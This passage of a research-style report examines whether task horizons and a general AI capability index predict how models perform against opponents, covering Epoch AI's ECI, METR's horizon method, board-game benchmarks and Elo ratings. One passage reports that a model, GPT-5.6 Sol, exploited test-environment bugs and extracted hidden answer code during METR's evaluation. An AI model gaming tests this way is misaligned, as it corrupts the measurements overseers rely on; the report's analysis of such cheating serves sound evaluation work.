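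If developers can push abilities in different directions, their priorities should be visible in what the general factor leaves over. Epoch AI looked for this in its component analysis. After the first component, which it interprets as general capability, it extracted a second one that is uncorrelated with the first. The second component has its largest positive weights on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task over many steps:

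| Benchmark | What models do | Weight on second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict physical events from images | −0.28 |
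| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model that is one standard deviation above average on The Agent Company and one below average on VideoMME gains 0.42 + 0.35 = 0.77 on this component from those two results. A colleague of the essay's author who saw the weights replied, "it's Claude". Anthropic made the five models with the highest values, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI made the five with the lowest, including GPT-5. Epoch AI therefore nicknamed the component "Claudiness".

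Anthropic has concentrated on models that write software and act as agents. If one ability controlled everything, that focus should have made its models equally strong in advanced mathematics, but it didn't. Epoch AI counts this as weak evidence for the contingent world. When Epoch AI ran the same analysis on random data of the same size for comparison, the second component was only borderline significant.

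Epoch AI filled gaps in the table by estimating each missing score from the five most similar models, which may also have helped. If those models often came from the same developer, this method would make a developer's strengths look more consistent than they are.

A second line of evidence doesn't depend on component analysis. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI calculates separate indices for subjects such as mathematics and software engineering. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates a model's capability using only its scores in that subject. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

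According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models scored higher in software engineering than their general ECI implied, and lower in mathematics. The software engineering advantage has persisted across most generations, and Claude Fable 5.1 still had it in September 2026. The weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general ECI.

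These gaps show that a developer's priorities can shift a model's relative strengths by a few points. But every major developer works on all of these subjects. The gap could be much larger for an ability that most developers ignore.

The domain indices cannot show whether models are improving more slowly in one subject than in another, because Epoch AI's method scales all the indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Suppose that in one year the leading models' general ECI rises by 10 points, while their log-odds of success rise by 1 on a coding benchmark and by 0.5 on a mathematics benchmark. The fitted slopes would be about 0.10 for coding and 0.05 for mathematics. Epoch AI divides each gain by its slope, so both domain indices would rise by 10 points.

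The slope absorbs the slower gain in mathematics, and nobody can recover that gain from the slope, because a benchmark can also have a shallow slope if it mixes very easy and very hard questions. The method can still reveal a sudden jump in one subject, or a family of models moving from below the general trend to above it. But an index of contests built this way would rise in step with the general ECI even if models were improving much more slowly against opponents. Epoch AI's Cyber ECI uses the same scaling, so it has the same limit.

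### A test on an unfamiliar game

Epoch AI proposed a more direct way to tell the deep world from the contingent one, by finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained on and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. It also saw two difficulties with this test. Outsiders don't know what models were trained on, so they cannot be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make the factor look narrower than it is.

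EBR-bench comes close to this test. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which a single player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gives three main reasons for choosing it. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to know it from training. It consists mostly of cards, so weak vision is not the main obstacle. It also requires long-term strategy and careful play from turn to turn. A person takes two to four hours to play through the section that Epoch AI uses.

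The model gets the rules and plays the section repeatedly, taking notes as it goes. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, it plays ten times. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two playthroughs.

In July 2026, the leading models did not improve with practice, even over 30 playthroughs, and they stayed far below an expert who completed 20 objectives. Their main weakness was basic tactics. Obstacles and hostile creatures remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round this way and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player loses 3.5 cards per round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round, so they got fewer than eight rounds.

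The models also explored very little. Players can choose among 32 basic types of deck, and the strongest decks may allow twice the score of the weakest. Yet each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although a later, more detailed guide had a larger effect. Epoch AI concluded that AI systems were still fairly limited by what they had seen in training, which fits the contingent world.

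These results also show how poorly task length can predict success at something unfamiliar. The low end of METR's task-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model than Opus 4.8, was at least five hours, longer than the two to four hours of one playthrough. But a person can need dozens of playthroughs to master the game, and the two to four hours don't include that practice.

Within about two months, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. Epoch AI charts each model's score next to the score its ECI would predict, and Astra's ECI gives little reason to expect such a leap. Lee lists Astra at 166, only 4 points above OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Epoch AI treated 10 objectives as the threshold for a person to beat AI. Suppose a model with an ECI of 162 completes 10 objectives. Even if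 the benchmark's slope were as steep as ARC-AGI's 0.21, 4 more ECI points would raise the expected score to only about 14.

Astra's leap depended on a single overpowered card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. Earlier models had used the card without working out its full potential. Epoch AI considered the strategy legitimate, and its best human player had also found it, but Epoch AI banned the card in September to measure broader skill. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card. Just as Epoch AI changed the rules to protect its test, an opponent in a contest might find a counter to a winning trick.

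Even so, frontier models now do better on average than the median person in Epoch AI's study and occasionally match the best. Fifteen people with varying gaming experience took part for up to 60 hours each, and two dropped out. Models have also begun to learn from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. At the time of the July audit, the gains were indistinguishable from zero or negative.

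The benchmark's scores may still understate what models can do. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, found no particular flaws in the game tasks but criticized the arrangements for memory and note-taking, most of which Epoch AI kept.

The cause of the rapid improvement is unclear. If no developer trained models on this game or similar ones, general progress must have carried over to it, as it would in the deep world. If developers added many kinds of games to their training data, the improvement could have come from that training, as it would in the contingent world. Developers seldom disclose enough about their training for outsiders to tell which happened. In either case, a high general index in July went with poor play, and a small rise in the index by September came with a large rise in the score.

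Models have also improved quickly at another complex game, the card game *Slay the Spire*. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026 they won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, though a few months earlier they could barely beat it. This game is much better known than Earthborne Rangers, so developers are more likely to have included it in training data. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on interactive environments that they have to work out for themselves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, leading models get nearly all-or-nothing results on it. Once such a model understands how an environment works, it generally needs about as many actions as a person would.

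Such abrupt progress is hard to forecast from a smooth index. A high index has also not guaranteed success at real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores of any model, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Although all six fell short, the ECI may still rank them correctly on such work.

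All three games are single-player, and none has an opponent who adapts. They test how far general capability carries over to unfamiliar tasks, which is only part of what a contest requires.

### Four abilities instead of one

There may also be a handful of broad abilities, more than the deep world allows and far fewer than the contingent world implies. In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI rebuilt the index with four ability scores per model. Each benchmark has four loadings that determine how much each ability counts towards the result, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

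- fluid intelligence, for abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI
- scientific knowledge and reasoning
- agentic capabilities, for long tasks
- legacy question answering, for older tests that models have largely saturated.

The extra abilities were added to place humans on the same scale as models. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA's difficult science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single index cannot reproduce this pattern, because it gives each test-taker one number, and whoever has the higher number should do better on both tests.

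The distinction matters for contests because the opponent is often a person. The ECI can rank models, but whether a model would beat a human depends on the abilities the contest requires. The researchers estimated that leading models were already ahead of every human group they considered, including committees of experts, in scientific knowledge and reasoning. In fluid intelligence, the models were probably ahead of the average person but still behind experts.

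The four-ability version predicted held-out scores far better than a single index did. But only 6% of the score table is filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities, so the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that a new model usually improves on its predecessor. The assumption about new models favors estimates in which all four abilities rise over time, so the results are weak evidence on whether the abilities would rise together without it.

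If the same models tend to lead on all four abilities, a general factor could explain much of that, as many psychologists believe it does for verbal and spatial ability in humans. A forecaster would still need to know which ability a task depends on, because models reach human levels at different times in different abilities. In the researchers' main projection, models pass committees of experts in agentic capabilities by mid-2027 but don't reach the top human performers in fluid intelligence until mid-2028. In four of their ten runs, the estimated positions of the human groups differed somewhat, which moved such dates by months or years. None of the four abilities represents skill against an opponent, so the projections include no date for that.

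## How closely task horizons follow the general factor

The argument's second premise is that task horizons rise and fall with the general capability factor. Many models have both a task horizon and a capability score fitted from other benchmarks. Across models released over several years, the two correlate closely, with an R squared of 0.85. The correlation is less useful for predicting differences between the leading models, and the evidence for it comes almost entirely from software tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

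### From timed engineers to a 50% horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Typical tasks are writing a working function or training a classifier. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times the tasks by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to finish each one as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models.

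METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If three people need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. About four people usually attempt each task. METR could not get valid times for 29% of the tasks, so it uses an expert's estimate for those instead.

Each model attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated and correct the scores. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

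log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *m* − *s* log₂(*t*).

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, *m* reflects how able the model is, and *s* is how much its log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. *p* is 50% when the right-hand side equals zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power *m*/*s*.

If *m* is 4.14 and *s* is 0.6, the 50% horizon is 2^6.9 minutes, or about two hours. The model then has a 64% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a four-hour task. It has an 80% chance on tasks of about 24 minutes, so its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. The critic Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work.

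A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so most of the uncertainty was about which tasks it could do.

### Human time in place of difficulty

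METR's curve has nearly the same form as the ECI formula, which also subtracts a difficulty from a capability and turns the result into a success rate. The main difference is that Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how well models do on it, while METR uses the time people needed to complete a task. Both methods describe each model's overall strength with a single number.

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, fit a Rasch model to METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. A Rasch model is a simple form of item response theory in which only the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty affect the chance of a correct answer. They estimated each AI model's ability without assuming that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. After rescaling, these abilities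 matched METR's horizons with an R squared of 0.996. A METR horizon is therefore very close to a one-factor score on software tasks, expressed in hours.

That match doesn't prove that one number is enough. In METR's data, when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, it got the same result every time in 83% of cases. A curve based only on the model's ability and how long the task takes humans predicts about 60%. Some of the gap arises because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty for every model. But Nguyen and Fithian also had to allow for some models doing better or worse on particular tasks than ability and difficulty predict, which this report counts as part of the residual.

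### Current values and doubling times

Lee lists approximate horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a lower bound of 16 hours.

The doubling time depends on the starting date. The writer Dror Poleg, working from METR's results file for 26 models, gives about 188 days since 2019 and about 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the larger task suite that METR introduced in early 2026, gives about three and a half months for recent models. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 4, 7 and 11, so the choice of rate determines much of the forecast.

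Errors in the human completion times affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for failed human attempts and for the small number of people who tried each task. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR's average leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

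The estimated doubling time could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more of METR's data. Witkin also objects that METR's human sample is very small and comes largely from its own circle.

The most recent values are the least certain. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails enough longer tasks. With so few long tasks, a few lucky or unlucky results can move a horizon in this range by several hours, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The much longer tasks that Kinniment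 and colleagues added in November should reduce this uncertainty.

Cheating added a larger uncertainty when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such runs. That 24-fold range equals about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. METR considers neither figure a reliable measure.

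### Converting capability into hours

Ho and colleagues tested the link between horizons and the general factor. They took the models for which METR had published a horizon, chose about 60% of them at random, and fitted a straight line from each model's capability score *C* to the logarithm of its horizon. They kept the other 40% to check the line. With the horizon in minutes, the result was

horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58).

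*C* in this formula uses the paper's original scale, on which GPT-5 scores 2.65, not the ECI's later scale, on which it scores 150. For GPT-5, the exponent is 3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58, or about 5.20, and the horizon is about 181 minutes. The formula also comes close to METR's figures for several earlier models.

| Model | *C* | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | about 4 minutes |
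| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | about 40 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 to 180 minutes |

Close agreement is expected because Ho and colleagues fitted the line to models from this period. *C* also usually predicted horizons better than a single benchmark did, which is more informative. Scores on GPQA Diamond gave an R squared of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a horizon. SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering as METR does, had a negative R squared, meaning its line predicted horizons worse than guessing the average for every model. A broad index seems to work better because it averages out the peculiarities of each test and can distinguish among weak models as well as among strong ones.

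The leading models gained about 0.55 units of *C* a year. By the formula, this multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year, so the horizon doubles about every four months. (Ho and colleagues give five months in their main text but four in a footnote.) Their 95% interval for the yearly gain, 0.45 to 0.67, corresponds to doubling times between five months and a little over three.

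The two measures also sped up at about the same time. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when the yearly gain in *C* rose from 0.35 to 0.69. Under the formula, those rates correspond to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months. Kwa and colleagues had separately noticed a possible change in doubling time in 2024, from seven months to four. The matching timing is good support for the premise because a general upward drift would explain it less easily. It is not conclusive, because the method that found the break also found one in 38% of simulated cases with no acceleration.

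### How far the conversion reaches

An R squared of 0.85 leaves 15% of the variance in log horizons unexplained, so the typical error is √0.15, or 39%, of their standard deviation across models. A standard deviation of two and a half doublings is plausible for models with horizons from half a minute to three hours. The typical error would then be about one doubling, so the formula would often be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

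The formula is too coarse to rank competing models. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 lay within about 0.2 units of each other, which the formula converts to a 2.1-fold difference in task horizon. The error on a single model is about as large as that difference.

Claude Mythos Preview may depart from the line. Marcus notes that its horizon was a record while its ECI was close to trend, and he infers that it was unusually good at coding but not a large step forward in general. He may be right, but its horizon is known only to be "at least 16 hours", so the size of the departure is unknown.

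The formula's errors grow outside the range of the data. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend to October 2028 and got a *C* of about 4.4 and a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of round-the-clock time or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The forecast is therefore sensitive to what counts as a week and to rounding, since a difference of 0.1 in *C* changes the horizon by about 45%.

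The rate of 0.55 a year may already be out of date. In The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the whole frontier had sped up that much, the formula would imply that horizons double about every two months, but published trends show a doubling every three and a half to four months. The tasks in METR's suite may have been too short to measure such growth, or Anthropic's models may have improved faster than everyone else's. A unit of capability may also now correspond to fewer doublings than it did in 2025.

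### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and found a kink between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people much longer are hardly more difficult for AI.

As an extreme case, suppose tasks of 3, 10 and 30 minutes were all equally difficult. A model slightly too weak for them would fail most of them and have a horizon under 3 minutes. A slightly stronger model would pass most of them and have a horizon over 30 minutes. A small gain in ability would therefore lengthen the horizon more than tenfold. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes a much larger gain in ability because tasks in that range get steadily harder.

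The flexible curve predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line on all twelve measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from around the time of GPT-4. The two approaches give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models, so the flat stretch hardly affects today's horizons and matters more for the history of the trend.

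Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relationship to stay straight for longer tasks either. Another flat stretch, say between one day and one week, would let horizons grow quickly with little gain in ability, while a steep one would make them stall. They also assume, without testing, that the tasks represent real work and that one ability value and one difficulty value describe each attempt well enough.

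Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, because a small gain in score can reflect a large gain in real ability, or the reverse. On his view, an R squared of 0.85 between *C* and the log horizon would support the ranking of models but provide little evidence about the speed of progress. The close match in doubling times is some evidence against his view, though both series come from tests with clear right answers.

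### Other work without an opponent

METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its earlier comparison of domains found much shorter horizons for visual computer use. It also found that the time humans take on video understanding tasks correlated only weakly with AI success, which is a problem for the method itself. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same weak correlation across a broad range of labour-market tasks.

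A weak link between human time and model success does not by itself refute a general factor. Models could still differ in a single ability, and tasks in a single difficulty, while human time measured that difficulty badly. Watching a two-hour film, for example, takes a person little effort but may be hard for a model. In such a domain, the capability score might predict success fairly well while the horizon would mean almost nothing. The second premise could then fail even though the first held.

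METR found that the agents it tested also did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with an automatic test. Newsroom America's explanation is that developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest to apply in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is vague and slow to appear.

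OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' estimated success rate on real research tasks inside the company rose from March to October 2026. The rate went from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the time horizon. If the two bands stand for tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a METR-style curve through the March figures crosses 50% success at about 50 minutes, and one through the October figures crosses it at about 2.2 hours. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is close to the trend on METR's suite. But the October horizon is far below the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

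The same two curves put the 80% horizon at roughly 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, so it barely moved. Those points lie far outside the two bands and could easily be wrong, but they agree with Naam's finding on the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon can evidently grow without a matching gain in reliability.

The kind of work affected success more than its length did. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but on only 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that run finished models. That 54-percentage-point gap is about five times the gap between the two length bands in October. If the kind of work matters this much among research tasks at one company, a horizon measured on METR's suite is weak evidence of performance on a task as different as outwitting someone.

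### What survives two steps

Predicting adversarial performance from task horizons relies on two correlations, one between horizons and the general factor and one between the factor and adversarial performance. A short derivation shows why these correlations multiply and when they don't.

Put all three quantities on a common scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the factor *F*, the log horizon *H* and adversarial performance *A*. The square root of 0.85 is about 0.92, so the first link is

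*H* = 0.92*F* + *e*,

where *e* is the part of the horizon that the factor doesn't explain. Suppose the second link has a correlation of 0.7. This value is only an assumption, chosen to be fairly generous. Then

*A* = 0.7*F* + *u*,

where *u* is the unexplained part of adversarial performance. On this scale, the correlation between *H* and *A* is the average of their product across models. Multiplying out gives four terms. The average of *F*² is 1, so the first term is 0.92 × 0.7. The two terms that multiply *F* by *e* or *u* average zero, because each unexplained part is by definition uncorrelated with the factor. The last term is the average of *e* × *u*, which is zero if the factor is the only thing that connects horizons and adversarial performance.

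The correlation is therefore 0.92 × 0.7, or 0.64, so horizons explain about 41% of the variance in adversarial performance. If the scores are normally distributed, the model with the longer horizon in a random pair would be the stronger competitor 72% of the time. The model with the higher general factor would be the stronger competitor 87% of the time.

The product rule fails if the unexplained parts, *e* and *u*, are correlated. Heavy training on long agentic tasks may lengthen models' horizons beyond what the factor predicts and also teach them persistence, which helps against an opponent. A correlation of 0.5 between *e* and *u* would raise the overall correlation from 0.64 to 0.78 and the variance explained to 61%. But a developer might instead train on checkable software tasks at the expense of skills that matter in contests. A correlation of −0.5 would lower the overall correlation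 to 0.50 and the variance explained to 25%.

Noise in the capability score makes the product too low. Ho and colleagues estimate *C* from a limited set of benchmarks, so part of its variation is error, which weakens its measured correlations with both horizons and adversarial performance. If 10% of the variation in *C* were error, dividing the product by 0.9 would correct for it, raising the estimated correlation between horizons and adversarial performance from 0.64 to 0.72.

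The two correlations must also be measured on the same group of models. The 0.92 comes from models released over several years, and correlations shrink among models of similar age. If both correlations fell to 0.5 among this year's leading models, their product would be 0.25, and a model's task horizon would explain only about 6% of the variance in how well those models do against opponents.

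## What changes when a task has an opponent

The argument's third premise is that adversarial performance rises and falls with the general capability factor. Adversarial performance is harder to measure than performance on fixed tasks, because the result also depends on the opponent.

### Contests, long tasks and hard tasks

Adversarial performance is how well a model does when another capable party is trying to stop or beat it, as in a chess game, a price negotiation or a break-in at a network with alert staff. Writing a compiler may take weeks and proving a theorem may be extremely hard, but both are fixed tasks with no opponent.

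Some security exercises look adversarial but have no opponent. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Someone designed the obstacles, but nobody reads the logs or closes the hole during the attempt. If each try independently has a 2% chance of success, a model that can try 100 times has an 87% chance of getting in, but only a 6% chance if a defender locks it out after three tries.

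Head-to-head rankings don't always involve an opponent. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) studies Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by having users vote between two models' answers to the same prompt. The models compete for votes, but neither reacts to what the other writes.

### Why a horizon needs a named opponent

The ECI formula and METR's curve both treat difficulty as a property of the task. In a contest, the opponent's strength takes the place of task difficulty. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) notes that an agent's performance in a multiplayer game depends on who the opponent is.

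A model's time horizon for chess depends on which opponent the evaluator chooses. If each side has 90 minutes, a game lasts up to three hours. A model might beat a beginner 99% of the time, a club player 50% of the time and a grandmaster 1% of the time. If the evaluator counted the game as a three-hour task, the model's 50% horizon would be three hours against the club player, much longer against the beginner and much shorter against the grandmaster.

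An adaptive opponent complicates this further. Suppose the club player loses 14 of the first 20 games, studies them and notices that the model mishandles one opening. The player then loses only 6 of the next 20. The model's overall success rate is 50%, but it was 70% in the first 20 games and 30% in the next 20. An evaluator therefore has to specify the opponent's time, tools and knowledge of the model as well as their skill. This is easy when the opponent is a fixed computer program, but the result then applies only to that program.

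### Elo ratings and the pool of players

The usual way to measure strength against opponents is the Elo system, which was designed for chess. It gives each player a rating *R* and predicts the chance that player A beats player B:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

If A leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, so A's chance is 1/(1 + 10^−0.5), or about 76%. A 400-point lead gives 91%. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI formula, with the opponent's rating in place of the benchmark's difficulty. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) describes how to fit all the ratings at once by choosing the values that make the observed results most likely.

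Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* fixed the scale by giving perfect play a rating of zero, which was possible because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9. Nobody knows what perfect play is in negotiating or defending a network, and a rating of 1500 in one group of players may not mean the same as 1500 in another.

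Ratings also depend on which players are in the pool. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. The table shows what Elo predicts when fitted to these results with one copy of each player, and with a pool made up mostly of copies of B or of C.

| Match | True win rate | One of each player | Mostly copies of B | Mostly copies of C |
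|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 67% | 55% | 89% |
| B against C | 52% | 64% | 52% | 52% |
| A against C | 90% | 78% | 57% | 90% |

A's lead over B is 122 points in the balanced pool, 35 points among copies of B and 368 points among copies of C, although the players themselves have not changed. A ranking of AI models could easily contain near-copies if it included many variants of one popular open-weight model.

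Liu and colleagues simulated how Elo ratings might affect model development. They gave each model a set of skills, gave each prompt a mixture of skills to test, and repeatedly added whichever new model would get the highest rating. The models increasingly specialized in the skills most common among the initial prompts and neglected the rest. Liu and colleagues explain that Elo rewards improvement against the average. A rising rating may therefore show only that a model suits the current pool.

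### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Elo assumes that skill is *transitive*, which means that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. All three have the same overall record, so Elo gives them equal ratings and predicts 50% for every match, and more games would not correct this error.

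*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) gives the exact condition under which Elo works. For every three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C must equal the log-odds of A beating C. In the cycle, the first two log-odds are 0.41 each, so the third should be 0.81, but it is −0.41. The example behind the table also fails, even though it has no cycle. Its first two log-odds, 0.20 and 0.08, add up to 0.28, but the third is 2.20. Elo averages over these discrepancies, while multidimensional Elo gives each player extra numbers to represent them.

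Cycles occur in practice. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) mentions them in the video games StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II, but finds that transitivity still seems to hold for many players. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* cites violations of transitivity among Go programs and even human chess players. According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), real-world games tend to have both a transitive part and a cyclic part.

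A general capability factor gives each model one number, so it can predict at most the transitive part of a contest. If the cyclic part is large, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, even a perfect measure of general capability will often predict the wrong winner. The factor could still predict a model's average result against a broad pool of opponents, which is a weaker claim.

### Average strength and exploitability

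Exploitability is how much a player loses to the opponent best suited to beating it, as opposed to an average opponent. A player can do better on average than another and still be more exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose that a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and that a pool of players chooses scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. Against this pool, a player who always chooses rock gains an average of 0.25 points per round, while a player who chooses at random averages zero. But an opponent who notices the pattern and always plays paper wins one point per round from the first player and, on average, nothing from the second.

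The *Nash equilibrium* of rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose at random. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Liu and colleagues note that an equilibrium strategy guarantees zero exploitability in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The guarantee does not extend to games with more players or partly shared interests, which include most negotiations.

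A weakness hurts a player only if an opponent can find it and steer play towards it. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position where Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, recommended a line of play as winning when it led only to a draw. Stockfish still beats any human, because human players seldom get the chance to exploit such errors.

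Benchmark scores average over many questions, so they resemble average strength more than exploitability. A model that fails in 1% of situations loses about 1 point on a benchmark, but an opponent who can create those situations at will could make it fail every time.

### Four hypotheses about adversarial ability

Suppose general capability is now 150 points on a scale like the ECI's and rises 15 points a year. Adversarial ability is on the same scale, and a model is evenly matched with an opponent whose strength equals its adversarial ability. The opponent here has a strength of 165 and does not improve.

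If adversarial ability follows the factor without delay, it is also at 150 today and will reach 165 in 12 months. The original argument depends on there being no delay if forecasters are to predict contest results directly from a trend in general capability.

If adversarial ability stays 10 points below general capability, it is at 140 today. General capability takes eight months to rise 10 points, so adversarial ability reaches each level eight months later than general capability does. The match becomes even after 20 months.

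If adversarial performance rises more slowly than general capability, say from 140 today at 9 points a year, the gap between them widens from 10 points to 16 after one year and 22 after two. The system becomes an even match for its opponent after about 33 months, 21 months after its general capability passes the same level. At a level of 180, the lag would be 29 months.

Adversarial performance might stay at 140 until developers train for it, however fast general capability rises. Suppose they begin in two years and the training adds 30 points a year. An even match would then come after 34 months, almost the same date as under slower growth, but with no rise in the first two years to warn of it. If developers began today, the even match would come after 10 months.

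| Hypothesis | Today | After one year | After two years | Even match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows at once | 150 | 165 | 180 | 12 months |
| Fixed offset | 140 | 155 | 170 | 20 months |
| Slower growth | 140 | 149 | 158 | 33 months |
| Flat until trained | 140 | 140 | 140 | 34 months |

The deep explanation of the general factor fits immediate or slightly delayed growth best, and the contingent explanation fits the flat line.

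### Data that would tell them apart

Elo ratings alone cannot show an offset because their zero point is arbitrary, and their growth rate cannot be compared directly with the ECI's because the two scales use different units. Researchers would need skill levels that exist in both fixed tasks and contests, such as the median professional and the best human expert. For each level, they could record when a model first matched it in each setting. Delays near zero between the two dates would support immediate growth, equal delays at every level would support a fixed offset, and lengthening delays would support slower growth.

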